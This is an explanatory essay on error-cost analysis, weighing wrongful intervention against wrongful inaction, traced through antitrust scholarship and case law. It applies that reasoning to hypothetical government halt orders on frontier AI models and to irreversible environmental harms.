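# Error-Cost Analysis: Weighing Wrongful Intervention Against Wrongful Inaction, from Antitrust to Catastrophic AI Risk

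## The two ways a regulator can be wrong, and how their costs came to be compared, 1973 to 1979

Error-cost analysis is a method in law and economics for judging a legal rule by what its mistakes cost. An authority that acts on incomplete evidence will sometimes stop harmless conduct and sometimes allow harmful conduct, and deciding takes time and money in either case. The method adds up these losses under each available rule and selects the rule with the smallest total. American scholars developed it in the 1970s, first for court procedure and then for antitrust, the body of law that protects competition from monopolies and cartels. *The GAI Report on the Digital Economy* (2020) extends it to regulatory rules, enforcement decisions and court judgments alike. A government deciding whether to order an AI developer to stop training or releasing a model faces the same kind of problem, though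 the size of the losses may be very different.

### Two errors and the cost of deciding

Suppose a large airline cuts its fares on a route a month after a small rival starts flying it. The rival complains of predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive out a competitor and then raising prices. The complaint may be right, or the cut may be ordinary competition, which antitrust law exists to encourage. If a court punishes an honest fare cut, it makes a false positive error, or wrongful intervention, and passengers lose the lower fares. If the cut was predatory and the court dismisses the complaint, it makes a false negative error, or wrongful inaction, and fares go up after the rival leaves.

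Suppose safety tests suggest that a new frontier model (one at or near the most capable level of its time) could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The government considers a halt order, which would stop the developer from training the model, deploying it or giving anyone access. If the model has no such ability, the halt is a false positive, and people lose the research, products and revenue the model would have produced during the halt. If the ability is real, allowing the release is a false negative, and the harm is whatever attackers then do with the model.

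Error costs are the social losses from both mistakes, including their effect on everyone else subject to the rule. Decision costs are the costs of running the system that decides: investigation, litigation, compliance and delay. Hylton (2009), in *Section 2 Symposium*, summarizes the method as choosing the legal standard with the lowest total expected cost of errors. Baker's *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis* (2015), which criticizes how conservatives have used the method, adds the transaction costs of the legal process, including the cost of gathering information before anyone files a suit. These costs matter because the two errors trade off only while effort stays fixed. A court that demands stronger proof will punish fewer innocent firms and miss more guilty ones, but a court that spends more on finding the facts can reduce both errors.

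The labels "false positive" and "false negative" can mislead anyone who moves between fields, because fields start from different defaults. Statisticians call the wrongful rejection of the default assumption a Type I error, or false positive. In a trial the default is that the defendant did nothing wrong, so a false positive is the conviction of an innocent person. A drug regulator's default is that a new medicine does not work, so a false positive is a bad drug on the market and a false negative is a good drug kept off it. In antitrust terms, approving a harmful drug is a false negative, because the agency let harm go ahead. The antitrust labels fit a halt order, where the authority steps in on a finding of danger. They would fit much less well if the law required every AI model to win approval before release.

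### From court procedure to predatory pricing

In *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (1973), Posner, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, set out to explain why courts have the procedures they have. He proposed that procedure serves to minimise the sum of error costs and the "direct costs" of lawyers', judges' and litigants' time. He gave a dollar of either cost the same weight, so spending an extra dollar on procedure to save 99 cents in error costs would be wasteful.

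Posner's first illustration, which closely resembles the AI halt, is whether someone facing deportation, the loss of a licence or the withdrawal of a security clearance should get a trial-type hearing. Lawyers had argued about this from a sense of fairness, or from whether the sanction formally counted as a penalty. Posner instead multiplied the probability of a mistake by its cost. Where a hearing is the best way to settle the disputed facts and the sanction is heavy, refusing one raises expected error costs considerably, and the hearing itself will often be cheap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hearing cut the chance of a wrongful halt from 20% to 5%, and that a wrongful halt cost 1 billion dollars. The hearing would be worth 150 million dollars, far more than the lawyers' bills. But this calculation omits the harm the model might do while the hearing runs, which in an urgent case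 could be the largest figure.

Posner thought the method would work even for laws with aims other than efficiency, provided that one could "in principle" put a price on failing to apply them. That is fairly easy for road accidents but much harder for a catastrophe.

A year later Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, moved from the single case to the drafting of the rule. They wanted to minimise the total cost of the legal process, which varies with a rule's precision. A precise rule is cheap to apply but catches some of the wrong people, while a vague standard can fit each case better but costs more to argue over. Diver gives an example in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 article in the same tradition. American aviation rules barred commercial pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday. That rule is easy to understand, but it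 grounds many pilots who should go on flying and may let others continue who should stop, so one rule can produce both kinds of error. A ban on any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk" sounds closer to the goal, but different officials will interpret it differently. Diver proposed estimating the social costs and benefits of each wording and choosing the one with the greatest net benefit. A rule that halted every AI model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would have the same advantages as the age limit and produce the same kinds of error.

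Antitrust came to the method through predatory pricing, where the two errors are unusually hard to tell apart because the suspicious act is a low price. In 1975, Areeda and Turner's *Predatory Pricing and Related Practices under Section 2 of the Sherman Act* proposed separating competitive from predatory prices by comparing price with cost. Their test treats a price as predatory if it is below average variable cost, which is the per-unit cost of inputs, such as materials, whose use rises with output. They did not write in terms of error costs, but their reasons are easily restated that way.

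Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick made the comparison explicit in *A Framework for Analyzing Predatory Pricing Policy* (1979). They looked for the rule that would minimise the sum of the expected cost of false positives, the expected cost of false negatives and the cost of administering the rule, which led them to a two-stage test. A court would first examine the structure of the market to judge whether the accused firm had the power to raise prices later and whether newcomers could easily stop it. The court would go on to examine prices and costs only if predation could plausibly pay. They reasoned that where predation cannot pay, nearly every low price is legitimate, so examining prices closely would mostly produce legal bills and false positives.

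Other scholars weighed the two errors differently. *An Empirical & Theoretical Comparison of Alternative Predation Rules* compared the Joskow–Klevorick approach with four others. One of them, Oliver Williamson's, would have stopped a dominant firm from expanding output for eighteen months after a rival entered, which would hold back legitimate as well as predatory expansion. Another, associated with Robert Bork and Frank Easterbrook, made all predatory pricing legal, which eliminates false positives but makes every case of predation a false negative.

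Antitrust lawyers often trace error-cost analysis to an article Easterbrook published in 1984, so they tend to learn it together with his conclusion. *Antitrust Error Costs* (Hovenkamp 2022) summarises that conclusion as the claim that false positives cost more because markets soon correct a monopoly while judicial errors persist. Baker credits Posner with first using the framework and Joskow and Klevorick with bringing it into mainstream antitrust scholarship, and he describes decision theory as a neutral tool. He seems right, because the method does not determine which error costs more. That requires evidence about markets, courts or, in the AI case, models.

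### The decision threshold

The comparison reduces to one line of algebra. Let p be the probability that the conduct is harmful, C(FP) the cost of a wrongful intervention and C(FN) the cost of a wrongful inaction. An authority that intervenes runs the risk of having stopped something harmless, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(FP). An authority that holds back runs the risk of having let harm through, at an expected cost of p × C(FN). Leaving decision costs aside, intervening is the cheaper course when

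p × C(FN) > (1 − p) × C(FP)

and solving for p gives the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which intervention has the lower expected cost:

p* = C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, p* is 50%, the ordinary standard of proof in a civil trial. Posner likewise observed that the civil standard implicitly counts a dollar lost by someone wrongly held liable as equal to a dollar lost by someone wrongly denied compensation. The threshold rises as wrongful intervention becomes more costly relative to wrongful inaction. Posner noted that deportation, a very severe administrative sanction, requires proof approaching the criminal standard.

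For AI halts, the ratio goes the other way. Suppose a wrongful halt costs $1 billion. If wrongly letting a dangerous model through costs $10 billion, p* is 1/11, or about 9.1%. If letting it through costs $1 trillion, p* is about 0.1%, and a government minimising expected cost would halt a model that was 99.8% likely to be harmless. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

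The probability p has to come from somewhere, usually a test. Imagine that 1% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A flagged model is dangerous with probability 90/585, or about 15%, because safe models are so much more common that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. A government that halts every flagged model will therefore be wrong in about 85% of its halts. Halting them all is still the right decision, because 15% is above the 9.1% threshold. The 495 needless halts cost $495 billion, while releasing the 90 dangerous models would have cost $900 billion.

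So a rule can be justified even if a high share of its alarms are false. Someone who objects to this one would have to argue that a missed danger costs less than 5.5 times as much as a needless halt (495 divided by 90), or that the inputs are wrong. The inputs are easier to challenge. If only one model in a thousand is dangerous, a model flagged by the same test has about a 1.8% chance of being dangerous. That is below the 9.1% threshold, so halting it would be a mistake. Nobody has counted the dangerous frontier models, so the true rate is unknown, and a weaker test would make the inference even less reliable. Economists modelling AI regulation have since taken up this difficulty.

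In the trillion-dollar case, a model that passes the test is still dangerous with probability 10/9,415, which is just over 0.1% and just over the threshold for halting. On these numbers the government should halt the models that pass as well as the ones that fail, so the test no longer affects the decision. Whether one takes that as a reason for extreme caution or as a reason to distrust the arithmetic at extreme stakes, it shows how much a single large number can change the result.

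*Recoupment and Predatory Pricing Analysis* (Kaplow 2018) describes the same factors in words: how likely the act is to be harmful rather than benign, how much harm liability averts if it is harmful, and how much benefit liability forgoes if it is benign. Kaplow criticizes analysts for spending nearly all their effort on the likelihood, although the two magnitudes can vary enormously from case to case and a few false positives even do some good. He also argues that the strength of evidence depends on how much more probable a result is under one explanation than under the other, which is called the likelihood ratio. In the example it is 90% over 5%, or 18. Kaplow illustrates this with a patient who has either bronchitis or pneumonia. A test result that is unusual for bronchitis may still point strongly to it if the result almost rules out pneumonia. An authority therefore cannot weigh the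 evidence of danger before considering the innocent explanation.

### Errors beyond the case decided

A threshold set for a single decision ignores how that decision affects everyone else who hears about it. Wrongful interventions lead firms to drop harmless or useful plans for fear of punishment, and wrongful inactions show others what they can get away with. These effects can fall on firms in quite different industries, and Baker uses parking to show why the analysis must include them. If the penalties for parking in front of a fire hydrant were savage, everyone would comply, so there would be no cases, judicial errors or legal bills. Judged by court errors alone, the policy would be perfect. But a doctor hurrying to save a life would not stop there, and nervous drivers would avoid legal spaces nearby in case an overzealous warden ticketed them. With no enforcement at all, there would also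 be no cases or errors, but fire engines could not reach the hydrant. Similarly, an AI regulator could have no wrongful halts on its record because its penalties scare developers away from useful work or because it never enforces its rules.

Judging a rule by how often it decides cases correctly can also mislead. Posner considered a pedestrian hit by an unidentified bus on a route where one company runs 80% of the buses and another runs the rest. If courts always held the larger company liable on its market share alone, they would be right about 80% of the time. But the smaller company would never pay for an accident and would have no reason to drive carefully, so accidents would rise.

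Baker warns that false positives do not always deter too much, nor false negatives too little, and Posner's treatment of crime explains why. If a criminal faces an expected punishment of X, and a law-abiding person faces an expected punishment of Y through wrongful conviction, then only the difference, X − Y, deters the crime. Convicting more innocent people raises Y and weakens the reason to stay innocent. By the same logic, a developer who expected a halt order however carefully it tested its models would have less reason to pay for the testing.

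How well the simple threshold fits a halt order depends on the order's purpose. Kaplow distinguishes decisions that act directly on the party concerned, such as a medical treatment, from rules that mainly shape incentives in advance, and he puts predatory pricing in the second group. For those rules the threshold is only an approximation, because the right decision depends on how much the prospect of liability deters harmful conduct and chills legitimate conduct. A halt order is closer to a medical treatment, because its immediate purpose is to keep a particular model from doing harm. The threshold therefore fits it better than it fits an antitrust fine, although other developers will still draw conclusions from the halt.

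Posner had recognised that an agency trying to prevent harm has little reason to weigh the harm of punishing the innocent, because such punishment does little to defeat its aim. An agency that both prosecutes and judges may also give more weight to winning a case than to losses borne by others. Its threshold for acting will then be lower than the one that minimises social cost, even if every official knows the formula. Posner took this as a strong argument for letting courts review an agency's findings of fact, even in fields where the agency knows more than the judges do.

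## Easterbrook's case for tolerating wrongful inaction, and its adoption by the courts, 1984 to 2010

The decision threshold favours neither error until someone estimates the cost of each. In American antitrust the most influential estimates came from the Chicago School, a group of scholars, many of them at the University of Chicago, who judged the law by its effect on economic efficiency. Their best-known book was Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). According to Baker, Bork wanted the law to reach only three kinds of conduct: bare agreements among rivals to fix prices or divide markets, mergers that left one or two firms in a market, and a limited group of exclusionary practices, mainly predation.

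Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at Chicago, gave a reason for leaving most other conduct alone. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (1981), a magazine essay against court-ordered break-ups of large firms, he argued that monopoly power usually corrects itself, because other firms notice the high price, enter the market and take the monopolist's customers. He doubted that some 400 federal judges, with little information and no coordination, could work out how large an efficient firm should be. He also thought they worked too slowly to matter. The government sued the aluminium maker Alcoa in 1937, and by 1951 Alcoa's market share had fallen from 90% to about 45%. He believed courts could reach only monopolies that lasted three decades or more, which were the most likely to rest on low costs. He was still willing to let courts fine firms and ban specific exclusionary practices.

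The Alcoa example only partly supports Easterbrook, because some of the correction came from public policy. After the Second World War the federal government sold aluminium plants it had built for the war to Alcoa's rivals, Reynolds and Kaiser.

### The argument of 1984

Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, extended the argument from break-ups to antitrust as a whole. He argued that every firm, joint venture and contract combines cooperation and competition, and that nobody can say what the right mixture is for a given market. Firms try dozens of practices and keep those that work, often without being able to explain why. A successful practice takes business from rivals, who sue before economists have understood it. The judge then sees an injured rival and a defendant with a poor explanation, and may conclude that a ban can do no harm. Easterbrook did not think more evidence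 would solve the problem. He imagined giving twelve economists all the available data on a business practice and an unlimited computer budget, and predicted that they would still disagree about whether it helped consumers.

*After Chicago*, a reply to the Chicago scholars, disputes this starting point, finding it very hard to believe that firms generally cannot explain what they do on purpose. It would sometimes require defendants to explain their conduct in court. If the reply is right, judges can reduce both kinds of error with fairly little effort by asking for the explanation. Easterbrook answered that a good explanation may need theory or statistics that a judge and jury cannot follow.

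Easterbrook next compared how long courts' mistakes last. If a court wrongly permits a monopolistic practice, the high price attracts competitors and the loss shrinks over time. If a court wrongly condemns a useful practice, every other firm that uses it faces penalties too, because later courts follow precedent. He accepted that the market's correction was not immediate, writing that "This long run may be a long time coming", and he described the central purpose of antitrust as making it come sooner.

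Easterbrook gave several reasons why a wrong precedent survives. Firms that would lose business if the banned practice were allowed have an interest in keeping the ban. Defendants usually deny that they used the practice, which is safer than admitting it and arguing that it helps consumers, so judges rarely hear the argument that might change their minds. In the *Monsanto* case of 1984, the Supreme Court declined to reconsider the ban on resale price maintenance (a manufacturer's control over retail prices) because the defendant had not asked the trial court to overturn it. Yet Easterbrook's own footnotes list two doctrines that the Court abandoned, one after 10 years and the other after 37.

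Easterbrook also argued that a small gain in efficiency can outweigh a much larger price rise. Suppose a firm sells 100 units at $10 each, exactly what they cost to make. It adopts a practice that gives it enough power to charge $11, and it loses ten sales. Society loses about $5 from those missing sales, half of $1 times ten. If the practice also cuts the cost of each unit by 30 cents, it saves $27 on the 90 units still sold. The calculation ignores the extra $90 that the remaining buyers pay, because that money moves from buyers to the seller and is not a loss to society as a whole. Someone who thinks antitrust should protect buyers would count it and would tolerate much less. Easterbrook left out what firms spend on winning and defending monopolies, although he conceded that it could make the total loss much larger.

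Finally, he considered how common harmful conduct is. Suppose 5% of tying arrangements, in which a seller makes buyers of one product take another, are harmful, and courts err 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 arrangements, courts would rightly condemn 45 and wrongly condemn 95, about two mistakes for each correct condemnation. Easterbrook thought it better to change the presumption than to run this risk. But a rule with many false alarms can still be worth having, as the AI testing example showed. Here, condemnation would still reduce total losses if allowing a harmful tie did more than about 2.1 times as much damage as banning a harmless one (95 divided by 45). His case therefore depends on the claims about duration and size as well as on these percentages.

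The same reasoning led him to support strict rules where most conduct is harmful. He endorsed the *per se* rule against cartels, under which courts condemn bare price fixing without considering any justification, and he cited evidence that enforcement against cartels had lowered prices. His argument supports tolerating only practices that are mostly beneficial or poorly understood.

### The five filters

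Easterbrook wanted judges to screen cases before applying the Rule of Reason, the open-ended inquiry in which a court weighs a practice's good and bad effects. He complained that when everything is relevant, no single fact decides the case and lawyers keep looking for more evidence. He proposed five filters, each of which could end a case early.

Under Easterbrook's approach, a judge would first check whether the defendant had market power, the ability to raise prices significantly without losing so many sales that the increase becomes unprofitable. Sylvania sold about 5% of American television sets and had more than 100 rivals, yet a lawsuit over its limits on where dealers could sell lasted over a decade. Easterbrook would have dismissed the case at once because dealers and customers could have gone elsewhere.

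The judge would then ask whether the defendant could profit by harming consumers. For predatory pricing, this is close to Joskow and Klevorick's first stage, since the answer depends on whether the firm could later recoup its losses. *Sports Illustrated* reportedly lost money for ten years before it turned a profit. In its fifth year, comparing its prices with its costs might have seemed to prove predation, but its publisher expected to profit from more readers and lower costs per reader. If a firm could not profit from its conduct by reducing competition, Easterbrook expected its losses to end the conduct.

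A case that survived these two filters would still fail or succeed quickly if the restraint was "naked", meaning that rivals had agreed on prices without combining any of their operations. Courts would condemn that outright. For practices that might have benefits, he proposed three more filters:

- Do all or nearly all firms in the industry use the same restraint? If they do not, buyers can choose a firm that does without it. Easterbrook thought it would be hard to list ten cases in antitrust history that passed this filter.
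- Did output or market share fall after the firm adopted the practice? If the evidence is too old, has the firm used the practice for five years without substantially losing its position? Growth or survival suggests that customers benefit.
- Who is suing? When General Motors and Toyota planned to build small cars together in California, Chrysler sued. If the venture had been a scheme to raise prices, Chrysler would have gained from it, so Easterbrook took the suit as a sign that Chrysler expected lower prices.

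The five-year test is nearly circular. If a monopoly has lasted because nobody could enter the market, a judge applying the test may treat its survival as evidence that it helps consumers. Easterbrook would have allowed more time where entry was difficult, but judges would then have to measure that difficulty, which brings back some of the inquiry he wanted to avoid. The test based on the plaintiff's identity can also mislead, because a monopolist that shuts out a competitor can hurt both the competitor and its customers, and the competitor may be the only one with enough evidence and money to sue.

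Richard Markovits replied in the same volume of the *Texas Law Review* with *The Limits to Simplifying Antitrust* (Markovits 1984). In *The Limits to Simplifying the Application of U.S. Antitrust Law* (Markovits 2010), he argues that the antitrust statutes require courts to decide whether conduct was intended to reduce competition, or did reduce it, and do not authorise them to choose the most efficient policy. On this view, the parties have a right to the court's best effort at a correct answer in their own case. He also argues that the filters fail on Easterbrook's own terms, because they are too inaccurate and too expensive to apply. Evidence could settle this second argument, but the rights argument would matter even if the filters saved money.

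Sullivan (2024), in *Against Efforts to Simplify Antitrust*, raises a more practical objection. He conjectures that attempts to turn vague antitrust standards into clear rules will rarely succeed without abandoning the standards, and that failed attempts leave the law looking more complicated. In an early assessment, Briggs and Calkins (1987), in *Antitrust 1986-87*, reported that courts were increasingly accepting the market-power filter, partly through the decisions of Easterbrook himself, who had become a federal judge, but that few courts thoroughly understood market power.

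### What self-correction requires

Easterbrook's comparison of how long mistakes last can be written as

cost of an error = loss per year × years until corrected

Let T be the number of years a wrongly tolerated harm lasts, and S the number of years a wrongful condemnation lasts. If the two mistakes cost the same each year, the decision threshold becomes

p* = S / (S + T)

Easterbrook suggested five years as a rough guide to how long entry takes. If a monopoly lasts five years and a precedent lasts 10, the threshold for condemning a practice is 10/15, or 67%. If the precedent lasts 37 years, the threshold is 37/42, or 88%. At these thresholds, courts should condemn a practice only on strong evidence. But if a monopoly lasts 20 years and the precedent 10, the threshold falls to 33%, below the ordinary civil standard. The argument therefore depends heavily on how long monopolies and cartels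 last, which economists have since tried to measure.

Correction works this way only if other conditions also hold. Easterbrook did not list them, so the six below are reconstructed from the steps of his argument.

1. The loss is bounded and accrues over time. A monopolist's overcharge takes something from buyers each year, so ending it in the fifth year prevents the loss in the sixth. Multiplying an annual loss by a number of years makes little sense if most of the harm arrives on one day. It also understates a loss that grows. A steady loss of $10 million a year comes to $50 million over five years, but a loss that starts at $10 million and doubles annually comes to $310 million.
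2. The harm itself creates the incentive that ends it. The high price hurts buyers and also tells other firms that they can make money by entering. Pollution has no such effect, because a factory that poisons a river does not make it profitable for someone else to clean the water.
3. Those who would correct the harm survive and stay free to act. New firms need customers, suppliers and capital that the monopolist cannot block. Easterbrook thought that restrictive contracts might slow entry but would not prevent it.
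4. The harm is visible. Potential rivals can observe a high price more easily than a hidden defect or a secret agreement.
5. Ending the harm roughly restores the earlier position. When competition returns, the price falls again. Buyers do not get back their past overcharges, but the market works much as it did before.
6. A wrongful intervention outlasts a wrongful tolerance. Easterbrook relied on precedent for this. A government order that lapses after 90 days, for instance, may do far less lasting damage than a Supreme Court rule.

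If the first or fifth condition fails, inaction may do enormous harm no matter how quickly somebody responds, and regulators of dangerous AI models have to consider that possibility. Failures of the other conditions mostly mean that an ordinary loss lasts longer than Easterbrook expected.

The sixth condition is complicated even within antitrust, because a decision that wrongly excuses a practice is also a precedent that firms in other markets can rely on. Competition may end the first monopoly while the legal rule allows others. A fair comparison would count all the harmful conduct that the mistaken rule permits and all the useful conduct that a mistaken ban deters.

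### The Supreme Court adopts the argument

Easterbrook's 1984 article discussed a pending case in which American television makers accused Japanese competitors of selling below cost for years to drive them out. He calculated that a cartel would need at least 30 years of high prices to recover its losses, and that high prices would attract new manufacturers long before then. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986). By five votes to four, the Court held that ambiguous evidence could not support an inference of conspiracy when the alleged plan made little economic sense. To reach trial, the plaintiffs needed evidence tending to exclude the possibility that the defendants had acted independently.

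The majority also thought that the alleged conspiracy's failure to succeed in over two decades counted against its existence. It said mistaken inferences in such cases were "especially costly" because they chilled the price competition that antitrust law protects. The dissenters objected that the majority had substituted its own economic assumptions for expert evidence that a jury could have believed. A general belief about false positives can in this way determine which facts a jury hears.

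In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court made the profit filter part of predatory pricing law. The cigarette maker Liggett had introduced cheap generic cigarettes, and Brown & Williamson responded with generics at even lower prices. Liggett said the aim was to force the price of generics back up, and a jury awarded it $49.6 million before trebling. The Court ruled for Brown & Williamson. It held that a plaintiff had to show that the prices were below an appropriate measure of cost and that the defendant had a realistic prospect of recouping its losses.

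The Court accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for about 18 months. Liggett lost because it had not shown that the company could recover its losses. The Court warned that low standards of liability could turn antitrust suits into a means of keeping prices high. The reasoning makes sense if predation can be profitable only through recoupment. It is weaker if a firm gains from a reputation for punishing rivals in several markets, because its profits may then appear outside the market in the lawsuit.

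The U.S. Supreme Court used the language of false positives most directly in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 statute required established telephone companies to share parts of their networks with competitors. A customer of one competitor claimed that Verizon had monopolised the market by filling competitors' orders slowly. The Court held that the alleged conduct was not monopolisation under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on monopolisation. It reasoned that such disputes were technical and very numerous, so judges could easily make mistakes that discouraged legitimate conduct. The Heritage Foundation's *Justice Scalia, Monopolization, and Economic Efficiency* praises the opinion for emphasising error costs and quotes its warning against "an undue expansion" of section 2 liability.

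The Court expected only slight benefits from an antitrust suit against Verizon because federal and state regulators had already investigated the same failures and imposed fines. The case therefore supports restraint much more strongly where another authority oversees the conduct than where none does.

In *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007), investors accused leading investment banks of conspiring to inflate the cost of newly issued shares. The Court held that securities law ruled out the antitrust claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises those markets, permits some joint conduct by banks and forbids other conduct that looks very similar. The Court expected antitrust judges and juries to make "unusually serious mistakes" in telling the two apart, which would lead banks to avoid useful cooperation. Here too, a specialist regulator could act against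 the harmful conduct.

The last of these cases was *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. linkLine Communications, Inc.* (2009). Small internet providers in California bought network access from AT&T and competed with it for retail customers. They complained that AT&T's high wholesale price and low retail price left them too little margin to survive. The Court held that they had no claim if AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell them access and its retail price was not predatory. It did not want to discourage price cuts, and it doubted that courts could supervise two prices and the gap between them. After *linkLine*, a firm could more easily tell in advance that a low retail price was lawful, and Easterbrook had wanted his filters to provide that certainty.

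### The Justice Department's monopoly report

The Justice Department made a similar case in 2008 in *Competition and Monopoly: Single-Firm Conduct Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act*, published after joint hearings with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency. The report used the error-cost method. It proposed that, where no more specific test applied, a monopolist's conduct should be unlawful only if the harm to competition was substantially disproportionate to the benefits. A practice that did somewhat more harm than good would have been lawful, on the view that courts cannot measure small differences reliably and that trying would discourage useful conduct.

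The FTC did not join the report, and three of its commissioners publicly objected that it protected monopolists too much. In May 2009, eight months after publication, Christine Varney, the new head of the department's Antitrust Division, withdrew the report. She said it had created too many hurdles to enforcement, and that recent events during the financial crisis showed that the government could not rely on markets alone to protect consumers.

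The withdrawal reversed the department's policy of tolerance within months and changed what it might argue, but the Supreme Court's rules of tolerance still bound it. So for the sixth condition, it matters which institution makes the mistake as well as which kind of mistake it makes.

### Decision theory after Easterbrook

Other scholars turned Easterbrook's argument into a more general procedure. In *Decision Theory and Antitrust Rules* (1999), C. Frederick Beckner and Steven Salop treated a court as a decision-maker that faces uncertainty and can gather more information. The judge starts with a presumption based on existing knowledge of the kind of conduct at issue. At each stage, the judge asks whether more evidence might change the decision, and whether the improvement is worth the cost of gathering it.

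Suppose a practice has a 30% chance of being harmful, and wrongly allowing it or wrongly prohibiting it would cost $10 million. Allowing it has an expected error cost of $3 million, so evidence that would settle the question is worth up to $3 million. The judge should hear that evidence if it costs $1 million and decide without it if it costs $4 million. A judge might therefore sensibly stop at one of Easterbrook's filters. But his fixed order may be wrong for some cases, because evidence of actual harm may be cheaper and more informative than a long dispute about market power.

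Keith Hylton and Michael Salinger applied the approach to tying in *Tying Law and Policy* (2001). Economists had built models in which a monopolist could use ties to exclude competitors. Hylton and Salinger replied that these models showed harm was possible but not how often it happened. Firms in competitive markets also bundle products, which suggests that many ties are efficient, so a court should start from a low probability of harm. Even a fairly accurate test will then condemn many harmless ties, for the same reason that a test for dangerous AI models flags many safe ones. Their argument improves on Easterbrook's invented 5% by giving a reason for the starting probability, but ties in competitive markets are only indirect evidence about what monopolists do.

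David Evans and Jorge Padilla, in *Designing Antitrust Rules for Assessing Unilateral Practices* (2005), called their version a "neo-Chicago" approach. They accepted the newer models in which a single firm's conduct can harm competition, and proposed using theory and evidence to estimate how likely that harm is before choosing a rule. This leaves more room for intervention than a general faith in markets does, because better evidence could move the rule in either direction.

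In 2010, Geoffrey Manne and Joshua Wright argued in *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* that false positives are a particular danger where firms compete through innovation. Economists have tended to explain unfamiliar products and business methods first as attempts at monopoly, and courts have been similarly hostile. A more favourable explanation has usually come later. Wrongful interventions would then be most common where they sacrifice the most future benefit. The history they describe is a good reason to distrust early suspicions, but it gives less guidance about an innovation that is harmful in a new way, because unfamiliarity can also hide the harm.

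Baker argues that conservative scholars make assumptions that consistently overstate how often false positives happen and how much they matter, understate both for false negatives, and overstate the costs of legal rules.

Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, oppose proposals to make it easier to hold large digital firms liable. They defend the traditional view that false positives cost more than false negatives in antitrust, which they call the Easterbrook Theorem and say the Supreme Court has embedded deeply in the law. This view raises the standard of proof under the threshold formula. If a wrongful condemnation costs twice as much as a wrongful acquittal, p* is two-thirds, so a plaintiff who shows that harm is only slightly more likely than not should lose.

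Murat Mungan and Wright's *Optimal Standards of Proof in Antitrust* also examines how the standard of proof affects what firms choose to do. In their account, a firm can try something unusual that helps competition, try something unusual that harms it, or keep to conventional business. A low standard of proof deters harmful experiments but may also deter useful ones. A higher standard protects useful experiments but lets more harmful ones through.

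## Harm that cannot be undone: irreversibility and catastrophe in economics and law, 1974 to 2009

Easterbrook could tolerate wrongful inaction because he expected new competitors to end the harm and prices to fall again. But stopping the conduct that drained a wetland or wiped out a species does not bring back what was lost. While antitrust scholars were learning to compare false positives with false negatives, environmental economists were working out how to decide when one of the available choices is permanent.

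### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop wilderness of uncertain future value. The economist Claude Henry published a parallel argument the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduced the model to its simplest form, in which an authority decides in each of two periods whether to develop the land or preserve it. If it develops the land in the first period, it cannot reverse that decision. If it preserves the land, it can choose again in the second period, when it knows what each choice is worth.

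Suppose a project earns 10 in each period, but has a 20% chance of proving harmful in the second. If it does, it earns nothing in that period and costs 60, and nobody can avoid that cost once the project has started. If the authority waits, it learns whether the project is harmful before deciding.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 if safe (80%) | Period 2 if harmful (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
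| Start now | 10 | 10 | −60 | 6 |
| Wait, then start only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Start now, if stopping were free | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18 |

Waiting has an expected value of 8, while starting now has an expected value of 10 + 8 − 12 = 6. Starting now would still pass a conventional cost-benefit test because its expected value is positive. By waiting, the authority gives up 10 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 12 in the second. If it could stop the project without loss, starting now would be worth 18 and there would be no reason to wait. The result does not depend on risk aversion, since the calculation only averages amounts of money.

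Option value is the value of keeping a choice open, and economists measure it in two ways. Arrow and Fisher's tradition measures what information is worth to someone who has waited. An analyst who expected to learn nothing would value a second-period start at 8 − 12 = −4 and never make it, so waiting would be worth 0. Learning raises the value of waiting to 8, a gain of 8. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) measures how much the right to postpone adds to the best available plan, which here is 8 − 6 = 2. Fisher presents the two measures as equivalent, but they differ in this example because a conventional analyst would have gone ahead without waiting. They coincide when the analyst would have waited anyway. Fisher admits that he, like generations of cost-benefit analysts, had replaced uncertain future benefits with their average.

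The possibility of learning also changes the decision threshold. If q is the probability that the project is harmful, starting now is worth 20 − 70q and waiting is worth 10 − 10q. Waiting is better once q exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. An analyst who ignored learning would approve the project until q reached 2/7, or about 29%.

All this assumes that the facts arrive whether or not anyone starts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and note that Arrow and Fisher's result depends on it. If the only way to discover the harm is to run the project, an authority that waits will learn nothing by the second period. A small trial may then be the best choice. Suppose a version one-tenth the size earns 1, reveals whether the project is harmful, and causes a loss of 6 if it is. If a full start follows a harmless trial, the expected value is 1 + 8 − 1.2 =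 7.8. That is more than the value of a full start at the outset and close to the value of waiting when the facts arrive anyway. This works only if the harm shrinks along with the trial, as a factory's pollution does. Even a small trial of an invasive species could do the full harm, because the species needs to escape only once.

### When the precaution is irreversible

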